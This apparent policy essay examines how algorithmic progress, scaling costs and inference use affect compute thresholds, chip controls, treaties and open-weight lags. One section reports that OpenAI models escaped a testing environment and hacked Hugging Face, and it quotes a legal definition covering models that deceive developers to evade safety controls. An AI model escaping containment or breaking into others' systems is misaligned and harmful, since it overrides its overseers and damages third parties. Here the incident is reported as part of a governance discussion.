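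Falling compute prices have the opposite effect, bringing more models above a fixed threshold. A run of 10^26 FLOP that costs $139 million now would cost $26 million in five years, when many more companies could afford it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. If the forecast is right, a regulator that could examine every model above the EU's 10^25 threshold in 2025 would have to be much more selective three years later.

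A fixed compute threshold covers more capable models as training methods improve, and whether that is a fault depends on which danger the law is meant to address. With 3-fold annual progress, a 10^25 FLOP model trained five years from now would be as capable as one that takes 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP today. It would be ordinary for its time but probably better than anything available in 2026. If the danger is that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the law should still cover it. The model matters much less if the danger is that attackers have better models than defenders, and most defenders already have a better one.

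### What steep costs would change

Algorithmic progress determines how quickly the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls below the legal threshold, regardless of how difficult the next frontier step is. A developer copying a two-year-old model saves the same amount of compute whether the next frontier model will need ten or thirty times as much as the last one.

Worse returns to scale could even make a threshold less useful, because developers would have less reason to pay for a very large run. If a developer that normally trains with 3 × 10^26 FLOP cut its next run to just under 10^26, its reducible loss would be about 19% higher under the *Meek Models* scaling law (α = 0.155), but only about 6% higher if returns were much worse (α = 0.05). One year of 3-fold algorithmic progress would make up for the smaller run in either case.

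A company could also wait for algorithms to improve. If the next step needed thirty times as much effective compute, algorithms improving 3-fold a year would supply it in about three years without more FLOP. Frontier models would keep getting better while training runs stopped growing. Companies already below 10^26 FLOP could stay there, and companies above it could drop below it as they moved compute into experiments or into writing better data. They could do this without intending to evade the law, although the law would give them another reason to do it.

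Slower algorithmic progress would have the opposite effect. At 1.5-fold a year, a thirtyfold gain would take more than eight years, so a developer who wanted it sooner would have to use more compute. Frontier training runs would stay well above the threshold, and it would take longer before older abilities could be reproduced with compute below it. The compute needed for an ability takes almost six years to fall tenfold at that rate, compared with about two years at 3-fold. This is the only way gains could become more expensive that would also make compute thresholds more reliable.

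If many efficiency gains appear only in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, flat training budgets would also slow algorithmic progress, and the threshold would remain effective for longer than the 3-fold figures imply. But this would do little to stop developers from using those gains just below the threshold. The design in Davidson's invented example already makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP, so a developer who stayed just below 10^26 would get nearly the whole benefit.

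Growth in the supply of chips has slowed, while algorithmic progress looks as fast as ever. The evidence so far therefore points to a slowdown that would not help these laws catch dangerous models. If chips became scarce and stopped getting cheaper, fewer ordinary models would exceed the compute threshold, but the compute needed to train a model with dangerous abilities would fall below it as quickly as before.

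Training-compute thresholds would work worst if the extra cost moved from training to use. Early in 2025, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier laws largely assumed bigger pretraining runs would produce better models, just as companies were turning to reasoning during use. Reinforcement learning counts towards the American and European compute totals, but it may add very little to them. If it initially uses 1% of pretraining compute, it raises a model's total from 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP to only about 9.6 × 10^25. The resulting capability gain can still be large, as it was from GPT-4o to o1, without the model crossing any legal threshold.

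### The disclosure of 4 December

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, many with considerably less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion thread, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. The low total therefore doesn't come from counting only the first stage of training.

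Kaplan went further the same day, according to 机器之心, saying that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limits on the speed of its own research. The forecast is only that this may be possible, and it comes from a company with a stake in the rules. But it describes the same outcome as the steep-cost scenario with fast algorithms, in which capability keeps rising after training runs stop growing.

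Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the backslashN thread that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and Opus 5.5 probably did too. The International AI Safety Report's estimate of $500 million for the largest training runs supports this, since that sum would buy roughly 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the prices in the table. Nesov also guesses that Anthropic's next large run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If these estimates are right, the American laws still cover the largest models but miss the group just behind them.

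Nesov finds this somewhat reassuring for anyone who wants to control AI through compute. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and methods discovered since then are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. But Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, and on these figures the compute needed to match it has already fallen to the legal threshold and would fall well below it with another threefold gain in efficiency.

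These numbers are guesses, and the disclosure showed how unreliable such guesses can be. Nesov had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, he halved his estimate of the hardware behind them and suggested he had been wrong about several other details of their design. He studies AI hardware closely, so officials with less experience would probably do no better. In practice, a regulator depends on the developer's own count. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) notes that the big AI companies usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, and that McCandlish acknowledged a competitive downside to publishing Anthropic's.

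Anthropic's models fell below the 10^26 threshold because methods improved, not because scaling had become too expensive, since returns to pretraining don't seem to have worsened. The threshold was already becoming less accurate under ordinary conditions, and worse returns to scale would give other developers more reason to use as little training compute as Anthropic does.

The European threshold has held up better. McCandlish expects a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to cover more Claude models than the American one does. But if the compute needed falls 3-fold each year, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP now will need less than 10^25 in a little over two years.

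### An incident outside the law

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't apply. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, thought it had been a mistake to settle for a narrower law after the governor vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

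According to IT之家, McCandlish argues that relying on the 10^26 training-compute threshold alone kept the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. If he is right, a company with billions in revenue had a model that could break into another company's systems, and the law didn't treat that model as a frontier model.

But a lower threshold might not have been enough. SB 53 mostly defines a critical safety incident by its results, such as death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurt nobody could fall outside that definition, whatever the model's training compute. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would require companies to report on more models without changing what counts as an incident.

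### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic has supported a lower threshold since June 2026. It described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it backed SB 53, and now proposes 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish says the change could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes its training is more efficient. A company that needs fewer FLOP to reach the same capability will have more strong models between the two thresholds. McCandlish is guessing about this effect on Anthropic, since he doesn't know its competitors' figures.

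David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would burden start-ups. In an October post about a draft federal bill from Anthropic, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He repeated the criticism on 30 November, and EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that rich companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so the rules could protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

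The cost argument is sound but limited. If compliance costs $2 million per model, that is 0.4% of the cost of a $500 million training run, but 14% of the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run, which is about $14 million at the prices used earlier. Sacks is also right to say "eventually", because the 10^25 FLOP run would cost about $2.6 million five years later.

Sacks's estimate of the frontier is less convincing. He puts leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10^25. Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that several of its frontier models had used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold. A law that set its threshold ten times below Sacks's figure would keep the present threshold of 10^26 and would not cover those models.

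A revenue cut-off would answer much of his objection. Under California's $500 million limit, a start-up with a 10^25 FLOP model would still have to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents, but it would not need to write a safety framework or assess catastrophic risks in detail. Without a revenue condition, a company could face all of these duties after its first $14 million training run. The two sides could therefore agree on a 10^25 threshold for the largest companies and still disagree about smaller ones.

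But exempting small companies assumes that they don't have dangerous models, and that becomes less likely to hold as older abilities become cheaper. The revenue condition protects start-ups, but it would also exempt a company with $50 million in revenue that reproduced a capability once limited to frontier developers, even though a large developer would have had to report on it. The Californian legislature's warning about smaller companies describes this situation.

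Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would restore roughly two years of coverage if algorithms improve 3-fold a year, and nearly six if they improve 1.5-fold. Legislators would then face the same choice again. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. At the faster rate, a fixed threshold would be out of date before most laws come up for review.

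Legislators could instead lower the threshold every year to keep up with a particular dangerous ability. At 3-fold annual progress, the threshold would have to fall by two-thirds each year. Because the price of each FLOP would also fall, the cheapest training run above the threshold would cost about a quarter as much as the year before. Starting from 10^25 FLOP and $14 million, it would cost $3.3 million after one year, about $800,000 after two and less than $200,000 after three. By then the law would cover university departments and small firms, which is what Sacks fears, yet every reduction would be needed to keep covering the ability that justified the law.

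## Would control of chips and data centres become stronger or weaker?

Governments can count chips, buildings and power lines without a developer's help, whereas compute thresholds rely on developers' own counts of the compute they use. If developers responded to steeper costs by building bigger training sites, controls on chips and data centres would give governments a stronger hold over the newest models. If developers instead used the extra compute to run their models, the work could spread across many ordinary data centres and become harder to control.

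### What a government can observe and restrict

Chip sales are the easiest place to start controlling AI hardware because few companies are involved. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest features. A government with authority over any of these companies can require a licence for each sale. The government has less control after the sale, since the buyer can resell the chips or rent them to someone abroad.

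Large data centres are hard to hide because they need building permits, grid connections and cooling equipment that is visible in satellite photographs. The table uses the same chip as before (4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, rented for $2 an hour) and assumes each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling.

| Training run | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Power | Rental cost |
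|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | 4 kilowatts | $14,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | $139 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 400 megawatts | $1.4 billion |

A 400-megawatt site uses as much electricity as about 330,000 American homes, so the power company has to plan for it long before it opens. A 0.4-megawatt site uses about as much as a large supermarket. Electricity records could lead an inspector to a frontier training run, but not to a run of 10^24 FLOP.

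Cloud companies know how many chips each customer rents and for how long. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report large training runs. A determined customer could still split a job between several accounts or providers.

A government can't learn from any of this what the chips are computing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making data centres report how customers use them. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to disclose how they divide their compute and an independent auditor to check those disclosures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research on more capable models and 19% to serve customers. Someone looking at its data centres from outside couldn't tell if those shares were reversed.

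Counting all of a company's chips also avoids one weakness of training thresholds, which is that a developer can escape them by keeping every training run below the legal limit. According to Kaplan, such a developer would still need a great deal of compute for its research, so a regulator who tracked chips would find it.

### Why costlier gains could tighten the hold

Suppose a developer trains its newest model on 30,000 of these chips and then takes two more capability steps, a year apart. The table shows the equipment needed for the second step, measured in today's chips. As before, k is the growth in compute per step and g is a year's progress in chips and algorithms. A developer using newer chips would need fewer of them and less power.

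| Case | Growth in FLOP per step | Chips after two steps | Power after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10, g = 4 | 3.6-fold | 380,000 | 0.5 gigawatts |
| k = 10, g = 2 | 7-fold | 1.5 million | 2 gigawatts |
| k = 30, g = 4 | 11-fold | 3.4 million | 4.8 gigawatts |

A site that draws 4.8 gigawatts needs the output of about five large nuclear reactors. Very few companies could pay for such a site, and none could build it without a government's cooperation. Officials could refuse a permit, or grant one quickly in return for inspections. With only two or three such sites in the world, officials could also keep inspectors at each.

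But this only happens if someone pays for the larger run. A developer that waits for better algorithms instead can keep using its existing site. A developer can also split a large run between sites, as Google did when it trained the first Gemini Ultra across several data centres. Ten half-gigawatt sites would still be easy to find, but inspecting them would take more people and possibly the consent of several governments.

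Large sites also let a government control only the newest models. If algorithms keep improving 3-fold a year, then in five years matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will need about 120 of today's chips, few enough to fit in an office building. If they improve 1.5-fold a year, it will need about 3,800 chips and five megawatts, a site that an inspector has a reasonable chance of finding. As with legal thresholds, slower algorithmic progress would help governments far more than worse returns to scale would.

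### If the extra compute goes into use

Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025) that the future of compute governance depends on where developers use their extra inference. They can use it at deployment, to answer customers' questions, or internally, to help train the next model.

If better performance came mainly from models thinking longer about each question, developers could spread the work across more places and would have less need for giant sites. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so developers like to keep them close together. Customers' questions are independent of each other, so a company can answer them in different countries. Governments would find it harder to track frontier models by watching the largest data centres. They would also lose quick approval of power stations as a bargaining tool, because companies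 without giant sites wouldn't need to build their own.

Capability would then depend more on who could pay to run the model. After training a model, a developer can use the same chips to run many copies of it, possibly millions. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference, the developer can run only 1% as many. The first AI system to match people at some job might cost more to run than their wages, which would give officials and safety researchers time to study it before it spread. Rich customers would get better answers than poor ones. By early 2025, OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference.

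Someone who stole such a model would save the cost of training it but would still have to pay to run it. A country with a tenth of its rival's chips could run only a tenth as many copies, wherever it put them. Dispersal therefore makes watching individual sites less useful and controlling the total supply of chips more important.

Limits on chips help against anyone who wants to use AI on a large scale, but not against someone who wants one answer. Ord (2025) added in an October revision of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a person seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon needs high performance on only a few tasks. More inference would bring more models up to that level, and limits on chips would have to be extremely tight to prevent this.

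Heavy use of inference compute at deployment also makes training thresholds less effective. Ord's rule of thumb is that multiplying inference by ten improves a model as much as multiplying its training compute by about five (0.7 of an order of magnitude). A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would therefore perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). By this estimate, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute set by the American threshold could match one trained with well over the threshold.

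Ord first wrote that this could break the strategy of governing AI through compute thresholds, but in his revised version he says only that it could complicate that strategy. He also notes in the revision that the gains often level off after inference has grown a few orders of magnitude. His main evidence that the gains might continue was OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. But o3 was also a better model, so the comparison doesn't show what 10,000 times as much inference would do for the same model.

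### If the extra compute goes into training

Developers can also use inference to make training data. A model can attempt thousands of proofs or programs, a computer can check which ones work, and the developer can train the next model on the successes. For subjects without clear right answers, a model could write many essays, edit them several times and keep the best. If a shortage of good text was limiting pretraining, this data would let pretraining grow again, and developers would still need giant training sites. They could still generate the data at scattered sites and use the giant one only for the final training run.

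Ord's more dramatic possibility is a loop like the one DeepMind used to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind started with a network that judged moves by something like intuition. Searching through thousands of possible continuations before each move made the program stronger but much slower. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of that search, so that it could play nearly as well without searching. Then it added the search again and repeated the process. Within 72 hours, the program won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it could play at about the level of a human professional without search.

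Ord doesn't claim that this will work for language models. The loop might stall early, need ever-larger models or take too long per round, and most human work can't be judged as clearly as a game of Go. If it did work, the government would know where the chips were but not how fast the models were improving, because the chips would use the same amount of electricity either way.

The public might not learn about the improvement either. Ord points out that the EU's training threshold requires oversight only when a company deploys its model, so a developer could greatly improve its internal models without telling anyone. Companies do keep stronger models to themselves. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had an internal model in August 2026 with a pretraining loss of 0.238, almost matching the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, which it released later. Outsiders learned about the internal model only in December,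 when Anthropic published its loss curve. Ord therefore wants companies to disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans for greater ones, information that counting chips cannot replace.

Physical control is easier in one respect when heavy inference happens inside training rather than at deployment, because the chips stay with a few identifiable companies. A government that wanted to slow those companies down would know whom to approach, but it would have less warning of when to do so.

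### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the limits a year later, partly because Nvidia had designed chips to fit just inside them, but has since loosened them. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip from its previous generation, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to review applications for such chips case by case, replacing its presumption of refusal.

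People still disagree about how strict the controls should be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS (Center for a New American Security), estimated that under strict controls, a developer limited to older, exportable chips would by 2027 pay roughly ten times as much to train a given model. But the developer would be only two to three years behind the frontier, provided that new algorithms remained widely available. CNAS assumed that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight or nine months, so it falls tenfold in a little over two years, which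 offsets the tenfold higher cost.

The tenfold figure was an upper estimate because it depended on the United States keeping the limit at its 2024 level and on nobody getting around it. Sales of the H200 violate the first condition, while smuggling chips and renting them from foreign cloud companies violate the second.

Steeper costs would change the delay only if they came from slower algorithmic progress. A tenfold penalty delays a rival by about two years if algorithms improve 3-fold a year, and by almost six years if they improve 1.5-fold. The penalty also grows as the exporter's chips improve. If compute per dollar rises 1.4-fold a year for everyone except the restricted country, that country's delay grows by about four months a year at the faster algorithmic rate and by ten months at the slower one.

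If returns to scale worsened instead, the delay would stay the same, but the rival would trail by less in capability. A tenfold shortage of compute sets it back a whole step when each step takes ten times the compute, but only about two-thirds of a step when each takes thirty times. But the rival would also find it harder to make up for the shortage by spending more. When a frontier run costs $500 million, a large state can pay a tenfold penalty and train the same model for $5 billion. In the earlier example with thirtyfold steps, a frontier run costs $28 billion after two steps, and the penalty would raise that to $280 billion.

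If the extra cost moved from training to inference, the restricted country would face higher costs on every answer instead of once per model. But limits designed around training might not raise the cost of inference. The H20, a chip that Nvidia built to comply with the 2023 limits, was much slower than the best chips at raw calculation but had more memory bandwidth than the H100, which suited it to inference. An exporter that expected most gains to come from inference would have to restrict memory bandwidth.

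The value of the delay depends on the ability. Fogelson and colleagues apply their distinction between bounded and unbounded measures to export controls. The controls can only delay a rival on abilities with an upper limit, but they can sustain a lasting gap on abilities without one. There is no upper limit on how many computer systems a country can attack or how fast it can attack them, so a country with more compute could stay ahead indefinitely.

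The argument holds only if the restricted country keeps making some progress in chips and algorithms, even if it is slower than the leader's. That is a safe assumption for China, which designs its own AI chips. The policy then delays some abilities by two or three years, and its value depends on what the exporter does in that time. For example, the exporter could repair software and screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

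CNAS adds that chip controls would work better alongside export controls on some trained models. A country that obtained a frontier model's parameters would avoid the whole training penalty, although it would still need chips to run it.

### A treaty with limits on training

Access to chips can also be a reward for regulating AI well. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. If each further gain needed many more chips, a country outside the agreement would have more to lose, so the threat of being denied chips would be stronger. The country would also have more reason to build its own chip industry, and if it succeeded it could ignore the threat. Unconditional export controls on China don't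 fit easily with this scheme, because they leave the exporter with less to offer in return for good behaviour.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligence an extreme danger, wants a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by its Technical Governance Team, proposes halting the development of superintelligence until someone can build it safely. The team accepts that this would cost industry and financial markets money and that inspections might expose secrets, but considers a race more dangerous.

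The proposal would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and oversight for runs above 10^22 FLOP. It would also ban post-training (reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage) above 10^23 FLOP.

Inspectors couldn't enforce these limits by looking for big buildings, because a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only 290 chips for 100 days. They would have to know where almost every AI chip was. The proposal would require monitoring of any cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen of the chips in the table would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a cluster too small to be monitored could not break the main ban quickly, though it could pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days.

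Worse returns at the frontier would make no difference to this treaty, which would cap training runs at about a hundredth of the American legal threshold, but the pace of algorithmic progress would matter a great deal. If algorithms improved 3-fold a year, after five years a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train today, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used. At 1.5-fold a year, the same run would produce a model that takes only 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP today. The proposal also tries to slow algorithmic progress by restricting some AI research, but inspectors would find new ideas much harder to detect than chips.

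Developers might also get more out of permitted models by using more inference, as Ord suggested. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested this by comparing models' benchmark scores, training compute and token use. Extra tokens raised scores by less and less, and eventually not at all. Models trained with more compute scored higher at every token budget, so a small model could not reach the top scores just by using more tokens.

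Ruiloba Portilla estimates that cutting training compute tenfold requires about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude). At that rate, a tenfold increase in inference replaces about 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, which almost exactly matches Ord's rate. The two differ only over how far a developer can substitute inference for training before it stops working.

Judging by the figures behind the estimate, inference seems to be a slightly better substitute than the estimate implies. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, models in the 10^24 FLOP group needed 1.6 million tokens and models in the 10^25 group needed 111,300, a 14-fold difference (about 1.2 orders of magnitude). The difference in cost is probably smaller still, because a model with less training compute usually has fewer parameters and costs less per token.

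How well the exchange works also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times the compute of the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of customer-service tasks. This is reassuring for a treaty aimed at superintelligence, because the abilities it is meant to prevent are likely to involve hard tasks.

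The plateau is less certain. Ruiloba Portilla found that on most tests newer models could use more tokens than older ones before their scores stopped rising. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) argues that some models now keep improving when given far more compute per task than they ever used in training. Tillman expects developers to get better at this by managing long contexts and using many agents together. If he is right, the plateaus Ruiloba Portilla found reflect the methods of 2024–2026, not a permanent limit.

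A treaty could allow for this by assuming that any permitted model will perform as if it had been trained with ten or a hundred times the compute. A ban meant to prevent the abilities of a 10^25 FLOP model would then have to start at 10^24 or 10^23 FLOP. A 10^23 FLOP training run takes 29 chips for 100 days and costs about $140,000, so each tenfold cut in the threshold brings many more legitimate projects under the ban.

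Ruiloba Portilla is more worried about Ord's training loop. The cost of achieving a fixed level of performance on one broad set of tests has been falling about 73-fold a year, though estimates vary widely with the method. Developers also make inference cheaper by building smaller models and training them on more text than the Chinchilla scaling laws recommend. Generating large amounts of good training data is therefore becoming affordable, but the study has no direct evidence that companies are running such a loop. A treaty that limited only training runs would not cover the compute used to generate the data.

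### Secret projects and the length of a pause

Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes the opposite approach to new algorithms. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two countries would track 98.5% of AI chips and keep them at audited sites. They would let AI advance quickly in the early 2030s, then pause mid-decade to work on making it safe. The plan assumes about ten years before anyone can build enough untracked compute to matter.

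Plan A would also make algorithmic discoveries public. Publication does little harm if every cluster large enough to use a discovery is under inspection. On 5 December 2026, the LessWrong user backslashN argued that Anthropic's disclosure undermines this reasoning. If a frontier model takes less than 10^26 FLOP, a much smaller secret cluster could use published methods, and untracked compute might be dangerous soon or already.

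Another user, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects are easier than the plan assumes, so the pause can't last as long. Frontier models take less compute than outsiders had believed, and better training methods seem easier to find. Each would shorten the time a secret project needs.

A rough calculation shows how much the disclosure could matter. Suppose the world has 20 million AI chips and 1.5% of them, or 300,000, are untracked. No single group is likely to control all of those, but a secret project with 1% of the untracked chips would have 3,000, enough for a training run of about 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The table shows how long the project would have to wait before published algorithms let it train a dangerous model with that much compute.

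| Compute a dangerous model needs today | Wait at 3-fold yearly progress | Wait at 1.5-fold yearly progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 4.2 years | 11.4 years |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |

A planner who believed the dangerous model needed 10^27 FLOP, when it needed 10^26, would expect the pause to last twice as long as it could. A project willing to train for a year instead of 100 days would cut more than another year from each figure in the middle column.

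Errors of this size are realistic. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic's Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, assumed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5, a model of the same class. At the faster rate of algorithmic progress, the difference between these two guesses amounts to a year of pause.

Nesov disputes that the disclosure ruins compute verification, because that depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. If they first appear in models well above Fable 5, a secret project with a few thousand chips would still need a long time to reach them. The disclosure is therefore bad news for treaties mainly because it shows how little outsiders knew about the compute they proposed to limit.

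The table leaves out that secret projects also need skilled staff who keep quiet, and that they have few chips left over for experiments. Published methods that work best in large runs might also help them less. In Davidson's invented example, however, the larger saving already applies at 10^25 FLOP, so a project with 3,000 chips would get the full benefit and only much smaller ones would miss it.

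Whether a secret project could do serious harm also depends on what models everyone else has. Under Plan A, the inspected sites would have built much better models before the pause, and their owners could use them for defence. Under MIRI's treaty, nobody would be allowed to have such models, so even a modest secret project might end up with the most capable AI in the world. Inspectors would therefore need to find nearly every hidden cluster under MIRI's treaty, but could miss a few under Plan A as long as those stayed behind. Under either plan, they could not safely miss many if a project only had to reach a fixed level of capability to do harm, such as the level needed to make a biological weapon.

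*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* considers the collapse of the agreement a greater danger than a secret project. A government that leaves the agreement can openly put all its inspected chips to work at once, and under Plan A it would have millions of them. The essay recommends preparing measures that would make it easier to limit compute after a breakdown, including a form of deterrence in which each side could destroy the other's compute. Steep training costs would make this threat more credible if they kept frontier work at a few enormous sites, because each government would know where the other's sites were. If most of the compute were in ordinary data centres that also served hospitals and banks, neither side could destroy the other's AI without attacking much of its civilian economy.

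## Would open-weight models keep up, and who would pay for them?

Most people and companies that want a capable model will never train one, but they can run one if a developer has published its parameters, or weights. Steep costs could end this if developers behind the frontier couldn't afford to train models worth publishing, or decided that such expensive models were too valuable to give away.

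### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

A developer spends money on hardware to get compute, and algorithms turn that compute into performance. Hardware and algorithms both improve every year, so a given level of performance gets cheaper (the access effect) and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). In the paper's main example, by the time a smaller company can afford to reproduce a large investor's dangerous capability, the large investor has found a more dangerous one.

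Steep costs weaken one of the two effects more than the other. In the table, a new frontier capability costs $500 million to train and nobody raises their budget; g is a year's progress in chips and algorithms.

| Case | Wait for a company with $5 million | Wait for a group with $50,000 | Capability steps a fixed budget gains in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10, g = 4 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 0.60 |
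| k = 30, g = 4 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 0.41 |
| k = 10, g = 2 | 6.6 years | 13.3 years | 0.30 |

If returns to scale worsen, the access effect stays the same, but the performance effect shrinks by a third, leaving the $500 million investor 1.4 steps ahead of the $5 million company instead of two. If efficiency progress slows, both effects halve. The investor stays two steps ahead, and the company needs twice as long to cover those steps.

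These waits apply only to people who train their own models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to wait for that capability, and the developer can't undo the release. How fast a capability spreads therefore depends less on what small developers can afford than on how far the best-funded developer willing to publish its weights lags behind the frontier.

### How far behind are open models?

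Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it measured the lag from the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better than that day's best open model. This method is generous to open models, because it counts an open model as level if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for reasoning models.

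Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers short hacking tasks and longer attacks on simulated networks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI (2026) had tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, two months before. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a result from October on cyber abilities.

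| Test | Open model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, general | DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | about 8 months |
| CAISI, general | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber | GLM-5.3 | – | 6–7 months |

The gap in cyber abilities narrowed from the 6–10 months that AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The gap in general ability may have widened slightly from Epoch AI's average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

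The true lag is probably at the longer end of these estimates, because open models do worse on tests their developers haven't seen. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of PhD-level science questions. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Some of that contrast arises because both models are close to the maximum score on the science questions. But Epoch AI also reports that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and notes that closed developers keep some of their best models out of any comparison.

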